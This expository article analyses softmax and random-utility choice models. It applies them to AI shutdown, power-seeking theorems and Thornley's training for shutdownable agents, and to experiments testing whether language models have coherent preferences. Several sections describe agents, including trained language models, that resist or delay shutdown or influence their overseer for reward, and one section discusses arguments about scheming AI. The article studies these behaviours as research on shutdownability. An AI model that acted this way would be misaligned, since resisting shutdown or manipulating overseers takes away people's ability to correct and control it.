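A softmax agent that values its shocks would refuse an offer to delete *c* from its menu, because any option might draw a high shock. Shutdown deletes every option, so an agent that plans ahead and counts future shocks as value can lose value by shutting down, even if none of the options it would have by staying on are good apart from the shocks.

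Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and continuing leads to a menu of 100 options worth −4 each, at temperature 1. An agent that counts its shocks as utility gives the menu its log-sum value, log 100 − 4, or 0.61, because the largest of 100 shocks averages 4.61. If the choice between continuing and shutdown also gets fresh shocks, this agent continues with probability 0.65. An agent that knows its shocks are errors expects only −4 from continuing, so it continues with probability 0.018. The two agents behave identically once they face the 100 options.

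### Planning ahead

For longer sequences of choices, the agent works backward with a recursive formula. Let $r(s,a)$ be the immediate utility of action *a* in situation *s*, let $s'$ be the situation that follows, and let β be a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then the value of being in situation *s* is

$$V(s) = T\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\beta\,E[V(s')]}{T}\right)$$

and the agent chooses among the actions by softmax, with $r(s,a)+\beta\,E[V(s')]$ as each action's utility. Economists call this model *dynamic logit*. John Rust used it in 1987 to study when the maintenance chief of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced engines. The same formula appears in *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to maximize reward plus *T* times the entropy of its choices. That agent has no shocks, but the log-sum value equals average utility plus *T* times entropy,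 so it puts the same value on a large menu.

Small advantages add up when choices repeat. Suppose the agent faces the same decision in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shutting down is still worth 0, and continuing means taking one of 100 options worth −4 and then deciding again. Solving the formula gives a value of about 6.07. The agent continues with probability 0.998 in each period and loses 4 units of systematic utility each time it does.

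In *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2012) compare discounted logit with a rule they call error-averse, under which adding undesirable options to a menu lowers its value. Both rules are ordinary softmax when the agent chooses once and has no future to consider. Their *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015) connects such rules with one parameter, κ. At temperature 1, the agent values a menu of *n* options at its log-sum value minus κ log *n*. With κ = 0 this is discounted logit, and the agent always welcomes another option. With a higher κ, it prefers to remove options whose value falls below a threshold. For *a*, *b* and *c* with κ = 1, the threshold is 1.31, so the agent would prefer to lose *b* or *c*.

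In the shutdown example, κ = 1 brings the value of continuing down to −4, so this agent continues only 1.8% of the time, like the one that regards its shocks as errors. At κ = 0.13 it is indifferent between continuing and shutting down. An observer who sees only choices from final menus, such as the 100 options, can't tell which κ the agent has, and so can't predict whether it will accept shutdown. (Fudenberg and Strzalecki also show that agents with a higher κ have a stronger preference for putting off decisions as late as possible.)

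### When numbers outweigh quality

The example depends on treating continuing as a single action that leads to the 100 options. If all 101 options are on one menu, softmax avoids shutdown 65% of the time even if the shocks are errors, because the 100 bad options together contribute 100 × exp(−4), or 1.83, to the softmax sum, while shutdown contributes 1. This happens even if the agent doesn't look ahead or like variety.

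With enough options, the effect can overcome almost any difference in quality. If one option is worth 10 and a million others are worth 0, an agent at temperature 1 picks one of the million 98% of the time. It takes exp(*g*/*T*) inferior options to match the probability of one that is better by *g*. Here that is about 22,000 options at temperature 1 and 485 million at temperature 0.5. A cooler agent is therefore much less likely to avoid shutdown merely because there are more ways to continue. In the example with 100 options worth −4, halving the temperature lowers the probability of continuing from 65% to 3%.

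This is the red bus/blue bus problem on a larger scale. If the million options are slight variations on one plan, they ought to share a shock and so count as a single option. A softmax agent's tendency to avoid shutdown therefore depends partly on how its designer divides up and weights the options. For example, if an engineer listed the shutdown option 100 times, or gave it a base weight of 100, the agent that continued 65% of the time would continue only 1.8% of the time.

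### More ways to live than to die

A maximizer with fixed utilities ignores inferior options, however many there are. But if we don't know the utilities, having more options can matter, because any of them might be the best. Turner and Tadepalli base their argument about power-seeking on this.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer goes left only when death has utility 10, which is true in two of the six.

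The general condition is *retargetability*, which applies to a decision rule with adjustable settings, such as the utilities, and two sets of outcomes, *A* (here death) and *B* (here the two fruits). The rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every case in which *A* is more likely than *B* into one in which *B* is more likely. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same case twice, the cases favoring *B* outnumber those favoring *A* by at least *n* to 1. For Pac-Man, *n* is 2, because we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's.

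The rule doesn't have to be good. The table gives the probability of death under six rules, and each column covers two of the six cases. The quantilizer and the best-of-two sampler use a uniform base distribution, and the satisficer chooses with equal probability among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
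| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Best of two draws | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rules favor survival in four of the six cases. The minimizer, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility, does too, because the ghost is as unlikely to be worst as it is to be best. The satisficer favors survival in two cases and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the pattern holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one.

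Making the agent more random leads it to favor survival in more cases. At a temperature of 20, Pac-Man dies only 42% of the time even when the ghost is worth 10, so the softmax agent now favors survival in all six cases. Choosing by rolling a three-sided die would also make survival more likely than death in all six. These results show that survival leads to more of the outcomes on the list, and aren't evidence of a drive to survive.

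Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow with an algorithm's capability. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room. No reward for items elsewhere gets it to leave, so it can't be retargeted toward outcomes outside the room. Algorithms that explore the whole level can be steered to far more outcomes, most of which require leaving the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will likewise become retargetable toward outcomes that require staying switched on.

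### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts utility functions but doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. If developers train an agent to accept shutdown, the rearranged versions of its utility function may be very unlikely, however many there are. Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote that reward may not even describe a trained agent's goals, because reward shapes what the agent learns without ensuring that the agent seeks reward in new situations.

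*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) criticizes Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's extension of this work. Their 2023 paper assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in the situations it met in training. Suppose one of these reward functions favors shutdown in a new situation. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces an equally likely reward function that favors staying on. With enough such states, the probability of shutdown becomes arbitrarily small.

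Thorstad objects that agents apply what they learn in one situation to others. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time doesn't become more likely to steal it just because they could also do several other bad things with it. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal albino ones either.

This objection works against counting reward functions, but the softmax effect doesn't rely on an assumption about which rewards are likely. A softmax agent that correctly gives every misuse of the snake a low utility will still misuse it often if there are enough ways to do so. Another of Thorstad's points applies to both arguments. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm should lower its estimate of the value of continuing. If the request lowers the utility of each of the 100 options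 from −4 to −8, the softmax agent continues 3% of the time instead of 65%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to the 2021 theorems that Turner and Tadepalli generalized. The first is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about the goals agents will pursue. The second is that feasible technical fixes could remove the problem. The third is that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

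Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* concludes that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary training will produce scheming AI, meaning AI that behaves well only to gain an opportunity to pursue other goals. A comment on the essay replies that it refutes an argument based on counting possible functions, which people known for counting arguments typically don't endorse. This dispute is about scheming, but the argument that agents tend to keep their options open also goes from the number of possibilities to their probability.

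Turner and Tadepalli's result is also hard to apply to the quantilizer, because it assumes a uniform base distribution over outcomes, while a quantilizer's safety comes from its base not being uniform. With *q* = 1/2, a quantilizer resists shutdown at most twice as often as the people it imitates, however many ways there are to resist.

### Does replacing argmax with softmax help?

*Argmax* is the mathematical name for picking the option with the highest score. In the comments on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, two people debate whether the standard worries about AI depend on argmax.

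One commenter thinks useful general AI won't be built on argmax, because estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that picking the highest one mostly selects for noise. The commenter argues that handling this uncertainty properly leads to something like softmax or *soft actor-critic*, a maximum-entropy method, and that small flaws in the utility function then stop mattering over long horizons, because every plan converges on *empowerment*, the ability to bring about many different outcomes. The commenter considers this good news for alignment.

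The other commenter asks which arguments would change. They argue that a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function would still estimate that avoiding shutdown was worth vastly more than allowing it, so under softmax it would avoid shutdown with a probability near 1. The first commenter answers that this assumes the designers have already failed. The other commenter still doesn't see why the case against argmax wouldn't apply equally to softmax.

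The second commenter is right about shutdown. If avoiding shutdown scores 20 higher than allowing it, a softmax agent at temperature 1 allows it about twice in a billion choices. Softmax also picks an overestimated option almost every time if the overestimate is large enough, as it did with the hack whose score rose to 2. The move toward empowerment, if it happens, makes shutdown harder, because an agent that seeks to keep its options open has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goals.

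But sampling can still produce very different results from searching for the best option. Another commenter imagines asking the language model GPT-3 for a 600-token essay in praise of a company. The highest-scoring text may be the word "good" repeated 600 times, and a search for the top score would tend to find something like it. Sampling would mostly produce reasonable essays because there are vastly more of them, even if each is less probable than the repetitive one.

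### Choosing a lifespan at random

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes using randomness to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before shutdown. Such an agent might always prefer more paperclips to fewer over five steps, but it has no preference between any five-step trajectory and any ten-step one, however many paperclips either contains. By Thornley's definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

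The proposal also needs a principle that Thornley calls *Neutrality*. An agent with no preference among lifespans shouldn't give up anything to make one of them more likely. For comparison, suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick a customer's free flavor, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavors should refuse.

In one of Thornley's examples, a paperclip maker can allow shutdown or resist it:

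| Action | Makes it to one step | Makes it to two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A softmax agent with the same utilities resists 65% of the time at temperature 1. The neutral agent compares the actions separately at each length. Resisting produces one fewer paperclip at either length, so the agent allows shutdown.

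Thornley argues that this agent can have a firm preference between allowing and resisting shutdown, even though it chooses randomly between lifespans. His reason is that a competent agent never gives any lifespan a probability of exactly zero, so allowing and resisting are two gambles over the same lifespans.

To train such agents, Thornley and co-authors let an agent play the same small game many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, with *k* possible lengths, a coin of value *c* earns

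$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *m* is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in all of the first four rounds. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.64, while switching multiplies it by 1.56. An agent that could remember would alternate. One that can't does best by choosing at random.

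*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works for simple agents moving around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. When the language model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing its human overseer, training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%. This result is ambiguous, because a model that had only learned to pick at random would also influence the overseer about half the time.

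*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the work posted on the forum LessWrong, addresses this problem. It trains the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 choices among trajectories that are short or long and good or bad. Afterward, both models choose almost evenly between the best short trajectory and the best long one. The test uses 500 prompts of a type absent from training. In these, as in the paperclip example, the model can delay shutdown at a cost. Doing so raises its expected score but lowers its score at each trajectory length.

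| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where delaying is the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Both averages are well below one half, so training didn't just make the models more random. In control tests, Qwen chose to delay shutdown when this improved its score at each length, and was nearly indifferent when delay had no downside. After training, Llama tended not to delay shutdown even when this would have improved its score at each length, so it had partly learned to avoid delay itself.

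Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. In one of the training grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal end of the game, or press a button for extra time and collect a coin worth 4. The neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3, though it could always get 4. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201 and still get a perfect score for usefulness, because the researchers measure usefulness separately for each game length. They chose this measure because an agent that preferred the longer game for its coins might resist shutdown for the same reason. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, because they act like maximizers that are certain they can't affect when shutdown comes, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

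### No preference, or a different one each time?

Under Thornley's definition, any agent that chooses randomly between two options lacks a preference between them. A random utility maximizer chooses randomly between lifespans, but on each occasion it has a definite preference for one of them. If it would give something up to get the lifespan it prefers, it isn't neutral.

Suppose a short and a long life are equally good on average, and each gets its own Gumbel shock at temperature 1. The agent chooses each half the time, as Thornley wants. Now suppose it can pay 0.1 to raise the probability of a long life from 10% to 90%. It pays whenever the long life's shock exceeds the short life's by more than 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which happens 47% of the time. A neutral agent never pays, but the random utility maximizer often does because each draw of the shocks gives it a preference between the two lives,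 even though that preference changes from draw to draw.

Thornley defends the principle about costs by arguing that a competent agent wouldn't be content to spin the wheel one day and bribe the server the next. That is reasonable for an agent whose attitudes stay the same, but an agent with passing tastes wouldn't be content with the wheel on either day, because it would rather have the flavor it craves. Training an agent to choose lengths at random therefore doesn't ensure neutrality, since the reward depends only on which lengths the agent chose and what it collected.

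The language models' results don't settle which kind of agent the training produced. A strictly neutral model would never give something up to delay shutdown, but Qwen still assigns this choice an average probability of 0.30. In the tests, Qwen chooses delay less than half the time when it requires a sacrifice, about half the time when it doesn't, and more than half the time when it also improves the score at each length. Symmetric shocks to the two lifespans would produce this pattern, but so would a neutral agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

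Varying how much the payment achieves would help distinguish the agent with passing preferences from the neutral agent that makes softmax errors at temperature 1. Suppose paying 0.1 raises the probability of a long life only from 40% to 50%. The agent with passing preferences now pays 27% of the time instead of 47%, because the payment achieves less. The neutral agent still pays 47.5% of the time, because it cares only about the size of the payment.

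## Do language models' choices fit a random utility model?

On any single prompt, a language model's choices fit a random utility model. Buchanan and Foster show that the Gumbel proof applies to a model that samples its next token from softmax, with the logits as the systematic utilities. Researchers can read these utilities directly from an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, whereas McFadden had to assume a distribution for the shocks and then infer commuters' systematic utilities from their choices.

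But these are utilities of tokens. Suppose a prompt lists one portfolio as option A and another as option B, and the model's logits for the two letters are 2 and 1. The model answers "A" 73.1% of the time. If we swap the portfolios and the logits stay the same, it still answers "A" at the same rate, so it now favors the other portfolio. Its choices between the letters fit softmax exactly in both prompts, yet it has no stable preference between the portfolios.

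Adding an option to the list also changes the prompt, so it can change every logit. The systematic utilities may then differ from menu to menu, and a random utility model that allows this can fit any behavior. It is therefore an empirical question whether one fixed distribution of utilities explains a language model's choices among portfolios, watches or moral wrongs.

A programmer can shrink the menu without changing the prompt by blocking some tokens just before the model samples. The other logits stay the same, so plain softmax still fits the random utility model. Softmax with a popular setting called *top-p* doesn't fit, because *top-p* keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and let the threshold be 0.7. With all three available, *a* has a probability of 66.5%, which is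 below the threshold, so the program also keeps *b*, rescales the two probabilities and picks *b* 26.9% of the time. If the programmer blocks *c*, the probability of *a* rises to 73.1%, so the program keeps only *a* and never picks *b*. Adding *c* thus raises the probability of *b* from 0 to 26.9%, which violates regularity. Buchanan and Foster switched *top-p* off in their experiments.

### Twelve models choose portfolios

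Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models available in June 2026. A typical prompt offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the model's choice. They read the logits of the open-weight models directly. For most of the proprietary models, they estimated the choice probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per menu.

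They scored each model on six requirements, where 1 is a perfect score. They corrected for the order of the options in every test except the one with identical portfolios.

| Requirement | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two copies of one portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
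| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models did well whenever the numbers in the prompt determined the answer. They did badly on reflexivity. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, meaning that they put nearly all their probability on one letter although both letters stood for the same portfolio. That mistake is harmless, but the failures of independence are more serious. Both Claude models scored close to 0.5 on independence. At a score of 0.5, adding the worse portfolio to the menu triples the odds or cuts them to a third. Google's Gemma 4 had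 the lowest score, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

A random utility model with correlated shocks can explain the violation of independence in the red and blue bus example, but no random utility model allows an added option to raise the probability of choosing an existing one. If a language model chooses between two portfolios at even odds, and adding a third that it never picks moves the odds to 3 to 1, one of the original two has risen from 50% to 75%. The scores record changes in odds rather than in each option's probability, so we can't tell from them how often such a rise happened. When a language model is already almost certain, its odds can triple with hardly any effect on what it picks.

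Large logits also lower a model's independence score. Doubling every logit doubles any shift in the log odds and lowers the score, even though the model ranks the portfolios as before. Gemma 4 reacts most strongly to differences in utility and has the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B reacts least and has the highest. Sampling at a higher temperature would raise Gemma's score without making its preferences more consistent.

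### Risk aversion, measured and installed

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, gets

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where a higher β means more risk aversion. A second number, *k*, converts differences in *V* into differences in logits. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011.

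Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with an 8% return and a 20% standard deviation and a riskier one with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. With the fitted numbers, Qwen3-8B would choose the riskier portfolio 67% of the time and Ministral 3 would choose it 44% of the time. So if someone lets a model invest for them, their choice of model affects how likely they are to get the riskier portfolio.

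The wording of the prompt can also change β. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a compact list, the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. Its choices barely changed, though, because its logits are so close together. In the same example, its probability of taking the riskier portfolio rose from 49% to 52%. For Gemma 4, which has much stronger preferences, β was nearly the same under all three wordings they tried.

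They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk aversion of their choosing. For each pair of portfolios, the training moved the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" toward $k(V_A - V_B)$, with *V* computed from the target β. On pairs that the model hadn't seen, targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 produced estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. (Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they report, neither does. The misses are small all the same.)

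An earlier version of the training, which worked mainly on pairs, hit both targets about equally well, but the resulting models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on independence, compared with 0.92 for the untrained model. The final version also penalized the model for changing its odds when a worse portfolio was added, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80. So a model that has the intended utilities on pairs may not carry them over to larger menus unless it is also trained to do so.

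### Which wrong is worse?

A model can use a formula to compare returns and risks, because both are numbers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, studied choices with no such formula. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at grazing cows or a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each wrong violates one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being.

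Wasson and colleagues formed all 21 pairs of seven principles and wrote out each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave twelve sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They turned reasoning off and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fit a single ranking, meaning that the model picked the higher-ranked of the two wrongs at least half the time in all 21 pairs. This is far better than chance, since only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 winners contain no cycle. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets. A random utility model, which amounts to a lottery over rankings, fit 13 sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets fit a single ranking, 6 met the 90% threshold, and 5 fit a random utility model. None of the sets from Llama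 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash fit a random utility model.

A lottery over 5,040 possible rankings fits fewer sets than a single ranking does because the single-ranking test checks only which option wins each pair. Choices can pass that test by having no cycles and still fit no lottery, as in Si's example with 90%, 90% and 60%.

A model can also fail the lottery test by a very small margin. Suppose it picks *x* over *y* 99.9% of the time, *y* over *z* 99.9% and *x* over *z* 99.7%. Any lottery that fits the first two numbers puts *x* above *z* at least 99.8% of the time, so the model fails even though its choices are almost perfectly consistent. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so they have no sampling error to allow for, and they record only whether a set passes. We therefore can't tell from their count of 13 out of 60 how far the other 47 were from fitting.

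The effect of order is harder to reconcile with a random utility model. Across each model and level of severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or the places where it broke down in 26 of 30 comparisons. For example, xAI's Grok treated physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

### How averaging creates consistency

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's twelve probabilities for every pair, as researchers often do. Four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a lottery over rankings. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people tend to. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its twelve separate sets of probabilities had fit a lottery.

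For example, suppose that with one wording, an agent picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, each 90% of the time, and that with another wording it does the opposite. No random utility model fits either set of choices. But averaged over the two wordings, the choices are 50% for every pair, which an even lottery over all the rankings reproduces.

The reverse can't happen. If a lottery over rankings fits each of two sets of choices, a half-and-half mixture of the two lotteries fits their average. Averaging can therefore make inconsistent choices fit a random utility model, but it can never make consistent choices fail. (The single-ranking test has no such guarantee, and Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two consistent sets average to a cycle.)

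Economists also pool choices, for example across the commuters in a town, treating each commuter as having fixed tastes. The pooled model then describes the population of commuters, which is what a transport planner wants to know about. When the pooled choices all come from one language model, the pooled model describes a population of prompts. It can predict how often the language model will choose *a* across many wordings without describing what the language model does with any one of them.

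### Utilities for 500 outcomes

The best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences is based on pooled data. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, presented each pair in both orders, and pooled the answers.

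They then fitted a model of Thurstone's type. Every outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own average μ and its own variance σ², drawn independently, so that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks *x* 76% of the time. Raising one of the variances to 9 lowers this to 62%.

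In this model, the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. The largest language models came close to this, with cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes. Larger models also had more definite preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

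Critics objected that in several cases the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did. A defender replied that the variances are there to absorb such influences, which is correct if the only concern is fit. A language model that always answered "A" would pick every outcome exactly half the time once both orders were combined, and the formula fits this perfectly with equal average utilities. But the variance would then describe the layout of the question rather than any wavering between outcomes, and a good fit on combined data can't show which of the two it describes.

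A 2026 essay, *do llms have desires*, repeated the procedure on seven recent models and found coherent preferences in all of them. Some preferences were desirable, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. Others matched disturbing earlier findings, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

The essay then tested whether the models would write better to bring about outcomes they preferred. Each model was told that a certain outcome would follow if its writing won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The tasks were persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, and a panel of three language models compared the results. No model wrote reliably better on any task for an outcome it preferred, and even a promise to save 1,000 lives had no effect.

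Telling the models to try harder improved their work on all four tasks, which is evidence against one reader's suggestion that they might already have been writing as well as they could. Another reader suspected that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The author replied that harmful outcomes, presented in the same way, did make the writing worse.

This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't motivate effort. It doesn't bear on whether the random utility model fits, since that model describes choices from a menu, not effort. The essay also concludes that misaligned preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern, which goes too far. If someone asks a model which of two patients should get a treatment and acts on the answer, a misaligned preference can cause harm even if the model would have made little effort to bring that outcome about.

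### Eighteen watches

All these tests used pairs, except where a third portfolio was added. On pairs alone, a random utility model rules out little, and regularity can't be tested. Chang and colleagues used larger menus. They told two low-cost models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to buy one Apple Watch for themselves and reply only with its number. The 18 watches differed in features such as size, color and price. One prompt offered a 46 mm watch in black for $329 and a 42 mm watch in rose gold for $299.

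The 8,807 menus consisted of all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Chang and colleagues showed each model every menu 2,000 times with the watches in random order, collecting about 17.6 million answers per model. They then searched for the random utility model whose choice probabilities came closest to the observed ones, using the Block-Marschak inequalities to define which probabilities such a model can produce.

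Neither model's choices fit a random utility model. The distance to the closest one was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0). Sampling error alone would typically produce a distance of no more than about 2. This is the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, so it grows with the number of menus. Moving about 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu would produce a distance of 13.39, and moving about 5 points would produce 7.22.

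The random order makes the result more convincing. One could instead fix an order for all 18 watches and list every menu in that order. If the model's choices fit a random utility model for every such order, their average over all orders would fit one too, because an average of random utility models is also a random utility model. The average doesn't fit, so the choices must fail to fit for at least one order.

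A habit of picking the first watch on the list can't explain the failure, because with a random order that habit spreads the choices evenly, and a random utility model can fit an even spread. A bias that grows with the menu could explain it. If a language model always takes the better of two watches but picks at random from a list of three, adding a third watch raises the probability of choosing the worse of the original two from 0 to a third, which no random utility model allows. Chang and colleagues measured the size of the failure but didn't trace its cause.

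An agent that chose at random from every menu would have a distance of zero, so DeepSeek's smaller distance doesn't mean that it chooses more rationally. DeepSeek seems to choose more randomly, since the width of its confidence interval implies that two of its answers to the same menu differ about 70% of the time, compared with just under half for GPT-6 Luna.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Options | Menus | Treatment of order | Main result |
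|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 states of the world | Pairs | Combined | Cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest models |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios | Pairs and triples | Corrected, except for identical portfolios | Few cycles, but unstable odds |
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven kinds of moral wrong | Pairs | Kept separate | 13 of 60 sets fit a lottery over rankings |
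| Chang and colleagues | 18 watches | Pairs, triples and larger menus | Randomized | Neither model fits |

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things, so "under 1% of triples" and "24 of 60 sets" are closer than they look. A set of seven moral wrongs contains 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the set fail the single-ranking test. If 1.4% of triples formed cycles independently of one another, about 40% of the sets would fail, which is the share that did. In practice cycles cluster, so the true rate among the moral choices was probably higher than 1.4%.

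Models also choose less consistently when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster showed an open-weight model pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times, and so a different portfolio each time. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required trading return against risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good. A list of 500 outcomes contains many pairs that are far apart in value, such as a parrot and a human life, and these keep the rate of cycles low. Wasson and colleagues grouped wrongs of similar severity, so most of the choices their models faced were close.

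All four studies also asked for an answer of a single letter or number. Wasson and colleagues point out that models can reach other conclusions when they are free to elaborate, and leave open whether deliberation would make moral choices more consistent. Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The models' choices became more decisive, but their bias toward one position also grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. This is a reason not to assume that reasoning removes the bias, though it is weak evidence about larger models trained to reason at length.

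### What a rejection means

Chang and colleagues reject the random utility model for GPT-6 Luna. Their result is compatible with the proof that its token choices follow such a model, because the proof covers one prompt at a time. The rejection means that no fixed distribution of utilities over the 18 watches, with shocks of any shape or correlation, produces the model's choices on all the menus. Someone who knew exactly how the model chooses between pairs of watches would still mispredict its choices from longer lists.

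Rejecting the random utility model also doesn't show that a language model has no preferences. Without exception, the models in the portfolio study favored higher returns with less risk, which is a preference in the ordinary sense. People violate regularity too when a seller adds a decoy, and we don't conclude that they have no preferences. An agent with stable preferences may violate regularity because a long list distracts it, or because it learns something from the list, like the agent that checked the weather forecast only after a third option appeared.

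A rejection also applies only to the version of the language model that was tested. Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its bias toward one position after a few hours of training on portfolios. Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models only on portfolios, so it is unknown whether such training would also reduce the bias in choices about watches or moral questions.

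## If any policy can be called a utility maximizer, what does the label say about safety?

The language models in the watch experiment could fail the test because the experimenters defined the options in advance and offered the same watch on many menus. Suppose instead that each option is a complete plan, specifying what the agent would do in every possible situation. Then the agent only ever faces one menu, so no behavior can fail the test.

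### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple recipe. (*Coherence arguments* are arguments, such as money pumps, that an agent must maximize expected utility or make dominated choices.) Call everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, a *history*. A deterministic policy picks one action *a* after each history *h*. Let the agent's utility at each step be

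$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and add up these utilities over time. If a robot's policy is to move left, then right, then left, it earns 3. A robot that departs from the policy at any step earns at most 2. So the policy maximizes *U*, and this remains true if the world is unpredictable, because the robot earns each point for its action and not for what the action leads to.

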